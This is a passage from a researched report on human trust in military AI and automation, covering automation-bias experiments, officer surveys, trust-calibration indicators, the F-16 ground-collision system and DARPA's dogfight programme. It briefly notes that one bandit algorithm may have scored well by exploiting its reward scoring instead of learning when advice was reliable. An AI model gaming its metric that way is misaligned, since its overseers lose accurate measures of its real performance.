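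Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how background knowledge of AI affects automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking other evidence. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to rely on it about as much as they should. They based this on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their understanding. They measured knowledge with two quiz questions, familiarity by whether people had heard or read about AI, and experience by whether they had programmed or used AI applications, and combined the three into an index.

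The predicted chance of switching after AI advice rose and then fell on every measure:

| Measure of AI background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

This is the pattern they predicted, but it is weaker evidence about over-reliance than it looks, because the percentages count switches after any advice, right or wrong. A participant who knows a lot about AI and rarely switches may be good at spotting errors, or may ignore advice altogether. A more informative analysis in the appendix measures how often people who did badly in practice switched from a wrong answer to a right one instead of the reverse. The share rose from about 50 per cent among those with the least AI background to nearly 70 per cent among those with the most, which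 suggests that the people with more background were better at telling good advice from bad.

The right-hand end of the curve is also based on very few people, since only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions correctly. Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in background and did not train anyone, so the curve doesn't show whether a short course on AI would make an army's operators more likely to accept wrong AI advice.

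### How far the public speaks for soldiers

Horowitz and Kahn argued that a public sample was reasonable because the task needed no expertise and relatively junior personnel would do it in real life. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) later tested this assumption in *What is Human in Judgment*. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with the 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

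| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| AI background index (0 to 1) | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Stated trust in AI (0 to 1) | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Switched when adviser was well tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Switched when adviser was still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Predicted to follow wrong AI advice, easier rounds | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row is the closest measure of the over-reliance rate. It covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer by looking carefully. Cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public. This probably understates the difference, because the study counted people as misled only if they switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Cadets were probably right at first more often, as they had been during practice, so they had more chances to be misled.

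The cadets trusted AI slightly more than the public did. A trust questionnaire alone would have suggested that the two groups would accept bad advice about equally often.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the cadets' results, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their statistical model gives some reason for doubt, because neither AI background nor practice scores made a detectable difference after controlling for group. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets all attended one American institution and earned a little course credit for taking part, while the public sample came from nine countries. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had used AI.

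Kahn and colleagues also credit the cadets for paying attention to how well tested the adviser was, which the public barely did. This is generally a good habit, but in this experiment the description of the adviser's testing was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so paying attention to it did not help the cadets.

The study's finding on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it should be followed, is less convincing. The study reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they accepted incorrect advice. But the public's total of 1,592 trials is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9 = 1,560). The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the participant was right from the start and the AI agreed. These participants had no different answer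 to switch to, so it makes little sense to call them averse.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, provides better evidence of aversion, using a close replica of an AI system that supports military targeting. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Adding explanations to the interface reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. The military sample was larger than West Point's and the task was more realistic, and the aversion contrasts with the uncritical acceptance that officials described after Minab. Whether the reduced aversion is an improvement depends on how many of the extra recommendations people accepted were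 correct.

These experiments suggest that results from the public are a poor guide to how often soldiers accept wrong advice, and probably overstate the problem among soldiers with no particular history with a system. Patriot's operators did have a history, because the Army had trained them to trust the system and they worked with it for much longer than ten rounds. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people make more automation-bias errors with aids that are constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varies. The aid in these aircraft tests was wrong half the time, so people had no reason to become complacent.

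Organisations can also decide how much their staff rely on a machine. Kahn and colleagues write that early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to review targets from Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza, were probably incorrect. They think its use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept. If so, a test of individual operators would miss the most important choice, which the commanders made.

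### Trust in a system that exists only on paper

Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College has studied the attitudes of more senior officers. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), he surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were aged 36 to 55, and future generals and admirals will come from this group.

Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, which describes something by a list of features and varies them all at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each one matters. Officers imagined a large war in which the US Army adopted a new AI-enabled technology against a peer adversary. Nine features varied:

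- the platform (ground, air or space)
- its purpose
- its precision
- its autonomy
- civilian casualties
- friendly forces saved
- its contribution to the mission
- how it was regulated
- which other country used it

Each officer rated nine such descriptions from "strong distrust" to "strong trust", and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

Precision had one of the clearest effects on officers' trust, which averaged 0.59 for a moderately precise system, 0.62 for a substantially precise one and 0.70 for a maximally precise one. Officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence (0.68) or protecting forces (0.66) than for strikes. Their trust was higher when the AI was not fully autonomous, and international regulation also increased it.

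The officers' preferences seem sensible and were fairly consistent. When the same description came up twice, their answers agreed 87 per cent of the time. Lushenko argues that the results contradict claims that service members uncritically defer to machines. But the experiment did not test deference, because it gave officers no machine to defer to. An officer could say she distrusts fully autonomous systems and still approve whatever a busy targeting screen recommends.

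The descriptions also included how many civilians died and how much the system contributed to the mission, which an operator would not know when deciding whether to rely on the system. Some features that raised trust are of little use in judging a particular output. International regulation, for example, may be a good reason to trust the people who bought a system, but it does not help an operator judge whether a radar contact is hostile.

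Part of the difficulty is that Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, which combines the attitude and the behaviour that Lee and See kept separate. The two can also differ among officers. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) reported that officers can support the use of technologies they do not trust. His surveys are therefore useful for predicting which systems the officer corps will welcome or resist. They can't measure how often officers over-rely on AI, because the surveys only describe systems and respondents never receive wrong advice from them.

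### Deciding before seeing the advice

A common proposal for reducing over-reliance is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, so that they think about the problem first and are less inclined to accept whatever the AI suggests. Earlier research gave this some support. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that deciding first reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, and in another experiment veterinary radiologists who decided first agreed with the AI less often.

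*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. Its 298 online participants imagined working in a university support office and predicted whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. About half saw an AI's prediction immediately, and the rest saw it only after giving their own first answer. Within each group, about half also saw an explanation listing the three most relevant facts about the student. The researchers wrote the AI's answers in advance and made four of the 15 wrong, so its accuracy was 73 per cent, close to that of people working alone in a pilot study.

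Participants who decided first were significantly more likely to end up agreeing with the AI when it was wrong, with odds about 1.6 times as high in the statistical model. Explanations had no significant effect on over-reliance.

Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put effort into a case were more open to the AI's suggestion. Another possibility is that deciding first made some people more committed to their mistakes. Over-reliance here includes cases where someone's own first answer matched the AI's wrong one, and a person who has committed to an answer and then sees the AI give the same one has little reason to reconsider.

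The result is too weak to reject the method, because there were only four wrong recommendations, the same four for everybody, and participants knew that their mistakes would not harm real students. But it does mean that a defence programme should test the method on its own task rather than assume it works. Participants who decided first also took 2.6 minutes longer on average to finish the study, or about ten seconds per student, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute in total.

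The finding also affects how to interpret the aircraft experiments, because all their participants had to answer before they saw any advice. If answering first changes how much people rely on advice, the rates from West Point may not apply to a system that displays its recommendation immediately, as the targeting tools discussed so far do.

Spillner and colleagues also compared what people said about trust with what they did. Reported trust and agreement with the AI had a correlation of only 0.25. Squaring this figure suggests that differences in reported trust account for about 6 per cent of the differences in agreement. Participants who felt they knew the subject reported more trust in the AI but did not follow it more. Explanations were associated with higher reported trust among those who decided first and slightly lower trust among those who did not, but they did not reduce over-reliance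 in either group.

### A signal for when to rely on the AI

Instead of changing how people decide, a system could tell them when the AI's advice is worth taking. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, propose such an indicator. A bandit algorithm is named after a gambler choosing between slot machines, who must find out which pays best by playing them. A contextual bandit also has information about the situation before each choice. Applied to the radar operator, the method would work as follows:

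1. The operator and the AI each label a contact as friendly or hostile, and the operator forms a provisional decision.
2. The bandit combines these opinions with facts about the case, such as the contact's speed and whether there is jamming.
3. For each possible label, it estimates the reward from similar past cases, where a correct label might earn one point and a wrong one nothing.
4. It picks the label with the highest score and compares it with each opinion. If it picks "friendly" and the AI has said "hostile", the indicator advises the operator not to trust the AI this time.
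5. The operator decides, the outcome becomes known, and the bandit updates its estimates.

In the simplest version Henrique and Santos tested, called LinUCB, the score for each label is

score = θ · x + √(xᵀA⁻¹x)

Here x is the list of numbers describing the case and the opinions, θ is the set of weights the bandit has learned for that label, and A records the past cases in which it chose that label. The first term is the expected reward. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which is larger when A contains few similar cases, so the bandit sometimes chooses a label to gather data on it. This exploration is reasonable when recommending news articles but hard to justify when the label is "hostile" and the system controls missiles.

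Henrique and Santos define miscalibration as the reward lost compared with perfect decisions. If a team could have earned 2,400 points but earned only 1,537, its "trust calibration distance" is 863. This measure is easy to calculate, but it counts every error as a failure of trust, including errors that nobody could have foreseen.

Henrique and Santos tested the indicator on records from three earlier experiments. In one, 1,169 people predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again. In another, 1,096 people estimated the risk that released defendants would violate the terms of their release. In the third, 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions in 504 colonoscopy videos. They tried three types of bandit on each set of records, one based on a linear model (LinUCB), one on a decision tree and one on a neural network.

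| Data | Maximum points | AI alone | Person with AI | Best bandit | Worst bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed dating, one group | 2,400 | 1,680 | 1,537 | 2,263 (linear) | 960 (tree) |
| Defendants, AI estimate shown after first answer | 1,100,000 | 663,560 | 635,340 | 744,700 (tree) | 546,800 (neural network) |
| Colonoscopy | 8,619 | 6,303 | 5,979 | 7,858 (neural network) | 4,380 (tree) |

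In all three, people with AI advice scored lower than the AI alone, so they could have relied on it better. The best bandit scored higher than both, but it was a different type each time, and the worst scored lower than people did without one. A programme would have to know in advance which type to use, and Henrique and Santos recommend first testing the candidates on earlier or simulated data.

Some of the gains may have little to do with trust. In the defendant task, people earned 100 points minus the gap between their risk estimate and the outcome, which counted as 0 for no violation and 100 for a violation. If a defendant has a 30 per cent chance of violating the terms, someone who correctly says 30 earns 58 points on average, while someone who says 0 earns 70. The tree's score was identical in all 100 runs and matches what it would have earned by predicting zero risk for everyone, if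 7,447 of the 11,000 cases involved no violation. It may therefore have learned to exploit the scoring without learning anything about when the AI was reliable.

The colonoscopy result has a different weakness, because the bandit may have done well partly by learning from earlier diagnoses of the same lesions. There were 8,619 diagnoses of 504 videos, so each lesion appeared about 17 times on average, and the bandit received the reward after each diagnosis. An operator facing new aircraft could not count on this repetition.

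Henrique and Santos applied the indicator to decisions that people had already made, so nobody in these experiments saw it. They present it as a way to measure lost performance and leave its effect on users to future studies. That effect is hard to predict because the indicator is in practice a second AI adviser, and an operator could over-rely on it too.

The method also assumes that the correct answer becomes known soon after each decision. A Patriot crew that wrongly holds fire may find out within seconds, but a targeting cell may not learn for weeks, if ever, whether the database entry for a building was correct. Henrique and Santos acknowledge that delayed or missing feedback would require changes to the method. An enemy who changes tactics can also make the bandit's past cases misleading.

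## The F-16's automatic ground-collision system: trust formed over years of use

Pilots using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) get feedback much faster than a targeting cell does. When a fighter is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, pulls the aircraft up and then returns control to the pilot, who sees the result within seconds. The US Air Force has used the system on operational F-16s since 2014, so researchers could track trust over several years among pilots whose lives might depend on it.

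The system is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot doesn't notice the danger or can't act on it. The pilot may be disoriented in cloud, fixated on a target, or unconscious because a hard turn has drained blood from the brain. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed the system with NASA and Lockheed Martin, attributes roughly half of all F-16 losses and 75 per cent of pilot deaths to ground collisions.

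### Why the system waits until the last moment

Auto GCAS combines the aircraft's GPS position with a digital terrain map to check the ground along the projected flight path. Just before it would be too late to avoid a crash, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 G, five times the force of gravity. Earlier systems only sounded warnings, which were often false alarms and couldn't help an unconscious pilot.

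*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the designers' three rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the mission, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last, even though it is the system's purpose. A pilot attacking a ground target flies towards the ground deliberately, and an unwanted pull-up would ruin the attack. Pilots can also switch the system off, which removes its protection.

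To find out when a pull-up stops being a nuisance, test pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and recovered by hand when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The engineers used the results to work out what they call a nuisance budget:

Nuisance budget = time to impact at which a pull-up no longer seems premature − time to impact at which a full-strength pull-up would just clear the ground

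To use invented figures, if pilots object to an automatic pull-up that starts more than four seconds before impact, and the aircraft needs two and a half seconds to recover, the system has a window of one and a half seconds in which to act. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up before that window opened, so if the aircraft is still diving, the pilot probably isn't going to pull up.

Earlier designers had used height above the ground instead of time. An aircraft at 1,000 feet will hit the ground in ten seconds if it is descending at 100 feet per second, but in only two at 500 feet per second. A fixed height that suits one rate of descent will be much too early or too late for the other.

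The trigger has to be very selective because real emergencies are rare. By 2016 the Air Force had installed the software on more than 600 F-16s, according to Air Combat Command, and AFRL counted ten aircraft saved between 2014 and July 2020, fewer than two a year. If 600 jets each flew 200 times a year and the system pulled up unnecessarily on one flight in 1,000, there would be 120 unneeded pull-ups a year, or more than 60 for every aircraft saved.

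The designers aimed to prevent 98 per cent of the ground collisions in the historical record. They may have accepted some of the remaining 2 per cent, since their rules rank not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions.

Pilots also get some notice before the system acts. Two chevrons on the head-up display, the glass in front of the pilot that shows flight information, move towards each other as the danger grows and meet when a pull-up is due.

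### What pilots told the researchers

The Air Force had been developing the system since at least 1983, and it "met fierce resistance from the pilot community", according to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from the Australian Society of Air Safety Investigators. Joseph Lyons, the AFRL psychologist who led much of the trust research, explained in Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust* that pilots at first did not like the system taking full control of the aircraft.

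Lyons and colleagues began with 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. These pilots trusted the system mainly because it had shown it could avoid false alarms. They also valued its reliability, the chevrons and the manoeuvre, which matched how they had learned to pull up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to software that overrides unsafe commands, adds that the off switch helped. Pilots seem to have been more willing to trust the system because they could turn it off.

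Test pilots had seen the system work many times, which ordinary squadron pilots had not. From 2015 to 2018 the researchers therefore studied about 500 operational F-16 pilots through surveys and interviews. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, describe the first year's interviews, which covered how pilots' opinions had developed, how well they understood the system, what stories they had heard about it and whether it had changed how they flew. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarises all three years:

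| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
| Pilots who had experienced an activation | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |
| Understanding | Little knowledge, much confusion | Growing | Good, with the system part of pilot training |
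| Unwanted activations | Early errors caused uncertainty | Growing concern about a new kind of nuisance | A fix on the way |

In the first year, pilots' trust was related to how well they thought the system performed, how much they expected to gain from it, and how far they expected machines in general to be perfect. The test community's good reputation and the obvious case for a device that prevents fatal crashes helped build trust, while early errors reduced it. According to Lyons, the effect of an error depended on whether pilots had the technical information to work out its cause.

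Some units flew with the system off that year, and some pilots turned it off for formation flights, presumably because a sudden pull-up next to another aircraft is dangerous. This is under-reliance if the system would have been safe to use, but the pilots didn't necessarily distrust it. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) describes a test pilot whose trust in the automation stayed fairly stable but who sometimes preferred to taxi by hand, because impatience raised the level of trust he needed before he would leave the automation in control. The study inferred this afterwards from tests that weren't designed to measure trust.

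By the second year of the study, stories of saves had spread through the squadrons. Lyons calls one of them, a student's rescue captured on video, the tipping point. This was probably the save of 5 May 2016, when a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training flight and the F-16 rolled upright and recovered by itself (*Fruits of Labor*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). According to Air Force Reserve Command, he and his instructor belonged to an Arizona Air National Guard squadron that trains foreign pilots. Aviation Week published the recording from his head-up display that September (Jackman, 2016, *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*). By the third year, the student's video had become "kind of legendary".

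### Experience and reputation

Trust in Auto GCAS rose over the years as more pilots experienced activations, which seems to support the usual lesson that experience builds trust. But even in the third year, when trust was "universal", about two-thirds of the pilots had never experienced one. Most pilots must have had some other reason to trust the system.

Pilots had some indirect experience of the automatic system. Instructors told them to practise with the Pilot Activated Recovery System (PARS), which flies a similar recovery when the pilot asks for one, so they could learn what the manoeuvre felt like. They could also learn when to expect it by watching the chevrons move as they flew low. But neither experience showed them whether the system would take over at the right moment.

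Most pilots depended on other people's stories for that. Even among pilots who had experienced an activation, most remembered one that was either unneeded or never confirmed as a save. About 26 pilots, a third of the third-year survey sample, had experienced an activation, whereas AFRL had counted ten aircraft and 11 pilots saved across the whole Air Force two years after the study ended.

Pilots needed both their own flights and other pilots' stories to judge the system, because the two provide different evidence. Flying with it for a few hundred hours teaches a pilot how often it interferes, but almost nothing about whether it will work in an emergency. Pilots could get evidence that it can work in an emergency only from others' stories of saves. Those stories don't show how often it interferes, because people don't share videos of uneventful flights.

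Reputation can also mislead. The Patriot crews of 2003 had also learned to trust a system mostly from what their organisation taught them. But the Army's confidence came from using Patriot against Scud missiles in 1991, and the fatal errors of 2003 involved friendly aircraft. The F-16 pilots, by contrast, heard about the same system doing the same job on the same type of aircraft. A pilot can also learn much more from a recording than from a rumour, because the recording shows how steep the dive was and when the recovery began.

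The study can't show how much each influence contributed, because saves, training, PARS and technical knowledge all increased over the same three years. Lyons also reports results for each year's sample, not changes in individual pilots, so some of the increase in trust may have come from new pilots who had never flown without the system.

### Whether the pilots were right to trust it

The system probably deserved more trust in the first year than pilots gave it. In tests that ended in 2010, it made 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If those pull-ups were independent and typical of service, the true failure rate was very likely below one in 550. But the testers chose the conditions, and the lack of failures doesn't show how many pull-ups a pilot would have found annoying.

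The system has also performed well in service. The highest official count, from AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. After the fourth save, the Air Force expected the system to save ten lives and at least 14 aircraft over the F-16 fleet's remaining service life.

Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* shows that counting saves involves some judgement in the case of the F-22. The F-22's version of the system uses a minimum altitude set by the pilot, not a terrain map. The Air Force Safety Center counts three F-22 saves, but Lockheed Martin accepts only one, from June 2020, when a disoriented pilot had rolled past 90 degrees and was diving at about 600 miles per hour. In one of the disputed cases, from 2016, the pilot recovered the aircraft himself after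 the system warned him. The Safety Center counts it because he had not known how low he was. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* gives a higher total of 12 F-16s and three F-22s, which no official source seems to confirm.

Trust therefore rose closer to the level the system's reliability justified, and in that sense became better calibrated. Pilots had learned more about the system, though its basic reliability probably changed little over those three years. But a dramatic video might have raised trust about as much in a worse system.

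The nuisance problem comes closest to testing this, because trust kept rising in the second year even as pilots grew more worried about unwanted activations. Perhaps they sensibly decided that a device that might save their lives was worth an occasional interruption. Or perhaps the saves had become so famous that pilots discounted a real defect. Lyons's third-year findings favour the first explanation, since pilots by then understood the problem, could predict it and had some control over it. Lyons and his team had also passed their results to the engineers, which helped to improve the system. This was useful for pilots but made the study less neutral, as did AFRL's role in both developing the system and leading the research on trust in it.

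"Very high and universal" trust may also include some over-trust. Lyons and colleagues had warned in 2015 that pilots might fly more aggressively if they believed the system would always save them, and that the chevrons could help them do so by showing how close they were to the limit. The designers assumed that pilots would fly as they had before. By the third year, pilots were using the chevrons in training and operations for strafing, in which an aircraft dives to fire its gun at targets on the ground. This may be a sensible way to avoid diving too low, or it may be the misuse the researchers feared. The published summaries don't compare how low pilots flew before and after they had the system, which would be needed to tell which it is.

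### Why the result may not carry over

Auto GCAS has the unusually narrow job of deciding whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground, which pilots always want to avoid. By contrast, a commander who uses an AI to choose between plans may disagree with it about the goal as well as the facts. An enemy can interfere with GPS, but the terrain doesn't adapt as an opponent would.

Auto GCAS's successes are also easy to see, because the pilot is alive, the aircraft is intact and a recording shows what happened. Maven's users at Central Command had no comparable evidence, because a successful strike doesn't prove that the intelligence behind it was current. Where good and bad recommendations look the same for weeks, stories about a system may spread as quickly as the F-16 video did, but with much less evidence to support them. Auto GCAS acts only on the pilot's own aircraft, so the study doesn't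 show how trust spreads across several drones under one supervisor.

The Auto GCAS in service also doesn't learn. Engineers can update it, but it follows the same rules from one flight to the next, so a save in Arizona is good evidence of what it will do in Alaska. *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explores a version trained by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and reward. If engineers retrained such a system after it entered service, it might start pulling up earlier or later, and pilots would have to learn its timing again.

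## DARPA's Air Combat Evolution: measuring a pilot's trust during flight

Auto GCAS flies an F-16 for a few seconds and then returns control to the pilot. In Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that DARPA began in 2019, software flies the aircraft through a whole dogfight, a fight close enough for the pilots to see each other's aircraft. The pilot stays in the cockpit and manages the wider battle, choosing targets, weapons and the overall plan, while the software handles the manoeuvres and tactics of each fight, according to *ACE*, DARPA's summary of the programme. DARPA hopes that the same pilot will eventually direct several uncrewed aircraft as well. Patrick Highland, an Air Force officer who researched the subject for his doctorate, calls this new role "fighter manager", according to Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat*.

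The arrangement only works if the pilot can take her eyes off the software, because watching it constantly leaves her no time to manage anything else. But if she never checks it, she won't notice when it is about to fly the aircraft into the ground. DARPA therefore set out to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" pilots' trust. Calibrating trust conflicts with increasing it when a pilot already trusts the software too much, because her trust then needs to be reduced.

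A pilot can't fill in a questionnaire during a dogfight, so researchers looked for signs of trust in how she divides her attention. *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022), a presentation given by the director of the F-35's operational test team, outlines the method. The pilot does a mission commander's task during a partly automated dogfight, and an eye tracker on her helmet helps show how her workload splits between the task and the dogfight. If she trusts the software, she should have more attention to spare for the mission.

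Much of this research has used L-29s, two-seat jet trainers that the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory has fitted with cockpit sensors. The AI generates control inputs and a safety pilot carries them out, according to the trade article *Automating Flight Control*. The pilot whose trust is being studied feels real turns, which a ground simulator can't reproduce.

### Disengagements, cross-checks and workload

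*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of the method in live flight with nine evaluation pilots from the Air Force Test Pilot School. The trial used nine vignettes, or short combat scenarios, in which pilots worked on a mission manager's task while monitoring an autonomous agent that controlled their aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers looked for signs of trust in three indicators: disengagements, a cross-check ratio and mental workload.

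A disengagement is when the pilot takes control away from the software. It is the easiest indicator to observe, and it measures reliance directly. Companies that test self-driving cars count the miles driven per disengagement, and Javorsek proposes counting flight hours per disengagement for combat aircraft. If pilots take over four times in ten hours, the figure is 2.5 hours. If it later rises to five, the software may have improved, or the pilots may have become more tolerant of its mistakes, so the figure can't distinguish a change in trustworthiness from a change in trust. It is also of little use for assessing a single flight, in which a pilot may never take over.

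The cross-check ratio can change from moment to moment even when nobody disengages anything. Pilots use "cross-check" for the habit of scanning their instruments in turn, and the ratio describes how much of a pilot's attention goes to checking the software. In its simplest form it would be:

Cross-check ratio = time spent checking the software ÷ total time

Suppose a dogfight lasts 120 seconds. The pilot spends 30 seconds checking the flight instruments, the opposing aircraft and the software's display, and the other 90 on her mission task. Her ratio of checking time to total time is 30 ÷ 120 = 0.25. If she spends 60 seconds checking in a second fight of the same length, the ratio rises to 0.5, which would suggest that she trusts the software less.

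The ratio does not show when the pilot looked. A ratio of 0.25 could come from thirty one-second glances spread evenly, with gaps of about three seconds, or from a single 30-second look that left the software unwatched for up to a minute and a half. Researchers also have to decide what counts as checking. When the pilot looks at an enemy aircraft, she may be judging the software's last turn or deciding which target matters most, which is part of her own task.

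People can also look at automation less often when they trust it less. Sato (2020), in *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust*, describes earlier flight-simulator research in which people performed a tracking task while automation helped them with a monitoring task. When the tracking became harder, they looked at the automation less often and reported trusting it less. They probably looked less because they were too busy, but a researcher who had only their eye movements would have concluded that they trusted the automation more.

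The third indicator, mental workload, can help explain why a pilot rarely checks the software. Workload is how much of a person's mental capacity the job takes up, and researchers can estimate it during flight from bodily signals such as heart rate. If workload is low, the pilot may well trust the software, but if it is high, the pilot may have no attention left to check it. Thompson (2022), in *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, set out to identify what else affects workload, including the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions and the information on the pilot's displays.

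Highland and colleagues treated a comparison with conventional trust questionnaires as validation of their indicators. This is a reasonable first check, but the study had only nine pilots. If the comparison was made pilot by pilot, a correlation would have to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant by the usual test. The study would probably have missed a link between reported trust and behaviour as weak as the one Spillner and colleagues found. The participants were also test pilots, whose job is to judge unfamiliar aircraft, so a squadron pilot might check the software at different moments or take over sooner.

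Even if all three indicators agreed perfectly with the questionnaires, they would not show whether the pilot's trust was appropriate, because they describe the pilot and not how well the software is flying. A cross-check ratio of 0.25, for example, may be too high when the software is winning comfortably at 20,000 feet but dangerously low when it is diving towards a ridge. Highland and colleagues state that future work still has to sort the trust they measured into appropriate trust, over-trust and under-trust.

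### Comparing the pilot with the software

The comparison still lacks a measure of the software's trustworthiness at that moment. SoarTech, which led a project on pilots' trust during ACE's first phase, was at the same stage. By late 2021 it had measured and modelled trust, and its next step was to assess that trust against what the software could do, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021).

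Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a SoarTech presentation, sets out a way to make the comparison, which he takes from the researchers Okamura and Yamada. It needs three probabilities:

P(trust) = the pilot's estimate of the chance that the software will succeed

P(auto) = the software's actual chance of success

P(man) = the pilot's chance of success if she does the task by hand

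She over-trusts the software if P(trust) > P(man) > P(auto), and under-trusts it if P(trust) < P(man) < P(auto).

Suppose the pilot would win a particular fight 60 per cent of the time. She thinks the software would win 80 per cent of the time, but it would really win only 50. She over-trusts it, and leaving it in control lowers the chance of winning by ten percentage points. If the software would really win 65 per cent of the time, she still overestimates it by 15 points. This would be over-trust by Lee and See's diagonal, but not by Okamura and Yamada's formula, because the software is still the better choice. Their test is more useful in a cockpit because it identifies only the errors that could leave whichever is less likely to win in control.

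It fits ACE less well in another respect, because the pilot has a second job. Chiou and Lee's argument implies that she may sensibly let the software fly, even if it flies slightly worse than she does, so that she can attend to that job. Researchers who inferred her trust from her behaviour would then wrongly conclude that she thought the software was the better pilot.

The pilot's own chance of success also changes during the fight. After looking at a map display for 20 seconds, she would need time to work out where the enemy was before she could take over safely. The longer she looks away, the worse she would fly by hand, so software that flew worse than she did at the start may fly better than she would a minute later, even though it hasn't improved.

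### A display of changing confidence

If the software's chances of success change from second to second, a pilot can't tell from an average reliability figure when to step in. Taylor traces one remedy to McGuirl and Sarter, who in 2006 tested a continually updated display of a system's confidence in its ability to do its task, showing the current level and the recent trend. People who used the display calibrated their trust better than people who knew only the system's overall reliability. It gave them a reason to vary their trust, which good resolution, in Lee and See's terms, requires.

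SoarTech used this idea and interviews with pilots to build a dogfight display in virtual reality. The cues appeared over the usual flight information and stayed in view when the pilot turned her head.

| Cue | What the pilot sees | Where the estimate comes from | What early trials found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | Whether her aircraft is on the offensive, neutral or on the defensive, and the trend | The dogfighting software | Pilots found it useful, though some wanted it only when on the defensive |
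| Win estimate | The chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, such as 75% | A separate assessor, using past performance in similar situations | Hard to calculate, and it has to be reliable to be useful |
| Manoeuvre warning | The direction and force of a turn some seconds ahead, with a voice alert for hard turns | A prediction of the software's next moves | Not fully working during the trials |

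These findings are pilots' opinions and engineers' lessons. They don't show whether the display improved anyone's calibration.

The win estimate comes closest to McGuirl and Sarter's display, and it is also the hardest cue to get right. If it reads 75 per cent in 100 similar moments, the software should win within 30 seconds in about 75 of them. If the software wins only 50, pilots will learn from the display to over-trust it. The estimate also doesn't separate fights the pilot loses from fights that are still undecided after 30 seconds. Both fall within the other 25 per cent, but she needs to know the difference because she would want to take over much more in the first case.

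Taylor suggests that the estimate may need to combine the software's own assessment with an outside one. If the software misreads the fight, the same error may also raise its confidence, and an outside assessment based on past fights may be unreliable against a new enemy tactic. The display also gives the pilot one more machine to trust, as does Henrique and Santos's indicator.

Updating the display too often can also cause problems. The software reassesses the fight several times a second, so the engineers had to slow the display to a speed people could follow. Okamura and Yamada go further and recommend showing a cue only when the operator's trust needs correcting, and some of SoarTech's pilots asked for something similar. This would give the pilot less to read than a continuous display, but the system would first have to detect that her trust is wrong. Taylor also notes that calibration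 will sometimes mean telling the user to trust the system less, which fits poorly with a programme whose summary says it "seeks to increase trust".

### Calibrating attention

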